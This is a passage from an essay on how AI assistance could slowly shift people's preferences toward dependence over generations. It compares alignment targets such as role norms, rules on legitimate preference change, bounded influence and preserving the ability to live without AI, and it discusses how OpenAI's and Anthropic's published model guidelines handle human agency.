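However, people can renegotiate roles. Parents who never wrote an essay may see no reason for a tutor to make children write one, and once these parents are a majority, they could change the standard. Professional rules tend to change more slowly than individual wants, so role norms might delay the drift for decades, but probably not for ten generations. The paper also recommends contractualist methods, which look for principles that everyone affected could accept. Negotiators could count the children who will grow up under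 a standard among those affected, but they would have to guess what those children would later object to.

The general assistant is the role most chatbot users want filled, but it is also the role with the vaguest norms. People have centuries of experience of what makes a good teacher or doctor. An employer would soon fire a human assistant who kept handing work back for the employer's own development.

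An advantage of role norms is that inspectors can test whether an AI follows them. For example, inspectors could send an AI tutor a thousand requests for finished homework and count how often it helps the pupil work out the answer instead.

### Rules for how preferences may change

Another approach regulates how people come to hold their preferences without limiting which preferences they may hold. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways, and that AI can increasingly influence how they change. An AI should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate change and holding back legitimate change. Locking in people's current preferences would meet the first requirement but not the second.

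Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures, so an election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins. Similarly, on a view that stresses self-determination, someone can legitimately come to prefer dependence if they had enough control over how the change happened. The AI in the example country would have to look at why people were joining the second group. It could take over for them if they had tried both arrangements and chosen, but it shouldn't if the public offices had made the coaching tedious.

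Self-determination doesn't settle every case. Someone might sign a contract that forbids them to hand their finances to an AI, then want to break it ten years later. Both the signing and the later wish express the person's own will. Children, who account for most of the drift in the example, are a harder case because a six-year-old has no settled values with which to approve or resist an upbringing.

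Kanwal and Tran make the idea more specific. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints. The last column of the table covers how each constraint would work in a population that was already contentedly dependent on AI.

| Constraint | What it requires of the AI | In a contentedly dependent population |
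|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values | Easy to meet, because people no longer value independence |
| Reflective endorsement | Act in ways the person won't regret, judged by their final preferences | Easy to meet, because people approve |
| Bounded influence | Keep preferences close to a baseline, such as life without the AI | Still protects people, if anyone knows the baseline |
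| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase the factual errors that preferences rest on | Helps where people overrate the AI or underrate themselves |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve people's options when it is unclear what they want | Seldom applies, because people's wants are clear |

The constraints have more effect while the drift is still under way, when many people want convenience but also value running their own lives. Kanwal and Tran suggest resolving such conflicts by changing the lesser goal to fit the deeper commitment. But the first constraint limits only the amount of conflict, so even at this stage an AI could satisfy it by weakening the commitment instead.

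Bounded influence offers the strongest protection against drift. The AI compares a person's expected preferences with what they would have been under the baseline. It keeps the gap below a limit at every moment, and also limits the total of those gaps over time. Suppose the momentary limit is 3 points on the 100-point scale for valuing independence. With a fixed baseline, the population could never drift more than 3 points from it. But if each generation's baseline is the society its parents left, ten generations could lose 30 points even if every AI obeyed the rule. A fixed baseline, though, would get harder to estimate as fewer people lived without AI.

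Kanwal and Tran present the five constraints as one possible set. They accept that how people would develop without intervention is the wrong baseline when their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They also suggest that requirements should grow with an AI's influence, so a system that talks to someone every day for years would face stricter rules than one that translates menus.

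Parts of the proposal can be measured now. Researchers can't observe preferences directly, but they could compare the choices that people who use an AI and people who don't make in the same situation. Kanwal and Tran found that students' mistaken beliefs affected which kinds of education they preferred, and that correcting those beliefs changed their preferences. Researchers could similarly tell people how well they would manage a task without AI and see whether they still wanted to hand it over.

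### Keeping people able to choose otherwise

Some protections don't require anyone to decide which preferences are legitimate. An AI could let adults hand over as much as they like while helping to keep independence possible for them and their children. In the example country, the clinics and offices would take over for anyone who asked but keep a way for people to do things themselves. The schools would coach every child, even after the second group became a majority. People could still come to prefer dependence, but they would pass the test of whether they could live otherwise.

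Kanwal and Tran's fifth constraint draws on a mathematical measure of empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone whose choices can reliably produce any of eight outcomes has three bits of control, and someone who can produce only two has one bit. But an obedient AI greatly increases the number of outcomes a person can produce. By this measure, an aristocrat with a hundred servants is very empowered, even if he can't cook for himself. To detect dependence, researchers would have to measure what people could do with the AI switched off.

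A society can recover a skill from very few people. Suppose one person in 100,000 can still run a farm without AI, and each skilled person can teach ten others a year. The number of skilled people would grow elevenfold each year, so the whole population could learn within five years. This assumes that there is enough food in the meantime and that people want to learn, which is the assumption most likely to fail. A small group of experts may therefore be enough to protect a society against the failure of its AI. But most people probably have to make some of their own decisions to find out whether they like doing so.

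Institutions sometimes restore a skill they had given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The Navy still had people who remembered how to do it.

Keeping human skills in use can also hurt people. Suppose complications follow 1% of operations performed by AI and 2% of those performed by human surgeons. If surgeons need a thousand real operations a year to stay in practice, about ten patients a year will suffer a complication they would otherwise have avoided. Simulators could reduce that number. But people who are content with AI would still bear the extra risk to preserve an option they don't want, and they could reasonably ask who made that decision for them.

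Diverse communities would help too, because they let people see other ways of living and let researchers compare communities. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* shows how easily such diversity could disappear. In one version of its model, two groups live in circumstances that suit opposite values, +1 and −1. If people copy each other strongly enough, both groups end up near 0, which suits neither. The same paper finds that when a developer gives every AI the same built-in values, groups become less distinct even if they have little contact with each other.

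A diverse society doesn't guarantee choice to everyone in it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling helped a distinctive community survive, but children who later wanted to leave it had less schooling. Communities that reject AI, like those that rely on it, might similarly fail to prepare their children for life outside.

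### Comparing the targets

| Target | Protection against drift | Room for legitimate change | Could anyone measure compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each date | None | Full | Yes, with surveys and votes |
| Today's preferences, fixed | Strong, if people still want independence today | None | Mostly, against a record made today |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Depends on the starting point and on whether reflection converges | Wide | Hardly, apart from short-term forecasts |
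| Role norms | Moderate, and stronger for tutors than for general assistants | Moderate, through renegotiation | Yes, by testing the AI against written standards |
| Rules for how preferences change | Strong with a fixed baseline, weak with a moving one | Wide | Partly, while people without AI remain for comparison |
| Ability to choose otherwise | Keeps dependence reversible but doesn't prevent the preference | Wide | Yes, by testing people without AI |

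Developers could combine several of these targets. For instance, an AI might follow adults' present preferences within the norms of its role, while schools and public services kept other ways of living open. The combination would still need protection from the people it served, because a majority that saw no point in coaching could vote to stop paying for it. A constitutional ban on ending the funding would raise the old objection to locking in preferences. A rule that slowed the change, for example by requiring two votes twenty years apart, would be easier to defend than a ban.

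### What developers say they aim for

Parts of these proposals already appear in the documents that leading developers publish to describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version organised around five values, including human agency. Facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

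OpenAI's new Model Spec comes close to rejecting extrapolated volition as a guide to action. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act on its forecast of the user's eventual choice as if the user had already made it. The user therefore has to do the reflecting, perhaps with the AI's help.

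Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The new guidance on supporting agency is one of them. In the example country, members of the second group could presumably ask the AI to stop coaching them, and it would comply. This respects people who have come to prefer dependence, but it also limits how much the Spec can protect them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A user who cheerfully asks never to make another decision would be a hard case. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

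Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". In the constitution, whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends on whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support while caring that they have other sources of it.

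This is a sensible standard for someone who can remember managing without AI, but the contented tenth generation would probably meet it too.

Both documents mainly concern what a model does for the person it is talking to. Anthropic gives more attention to the wider population, asking Claude to protect people's capacity to reason for themselves and to remember that it influences a great many people at once. But that passage is chiefly about beliefs and independent thinking, and people could reason well, hold varied opinions and still gradually lose interest in running their own affairs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. That restriction is reasonable, since a model that set out to manage a society's preferences would be deciding what the society should choose,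 but it means that people have to notice slow changes in preferences themselves.

Rules about individual conversations would probably miss such a change. Suppose every user hands over one more kind of decision to AI each year and endorses each step on reflection. No step breaks either company's rules, but after forty years the users have handed over forty kinds of decision, and their children have grown up without seeing an adult make any of them.

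Developers could look for slow changes in what people want, but they would have to study people as well as conversations. *Who's in Charge?* analyzed each of 1.5 million conversations separately, and Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) covers the same conversations. To detect a slow change, researchers would need to follow the same people for years, along with others who use a competitor's product or no AI at all. No company has that information about its competitors' users. National statistical agencies are better placed to collect it. Many already take part in international surveys that test adults' literacy and numeracy, and they could add a few tasks to do without AI, then ask whether people would want to do them again.
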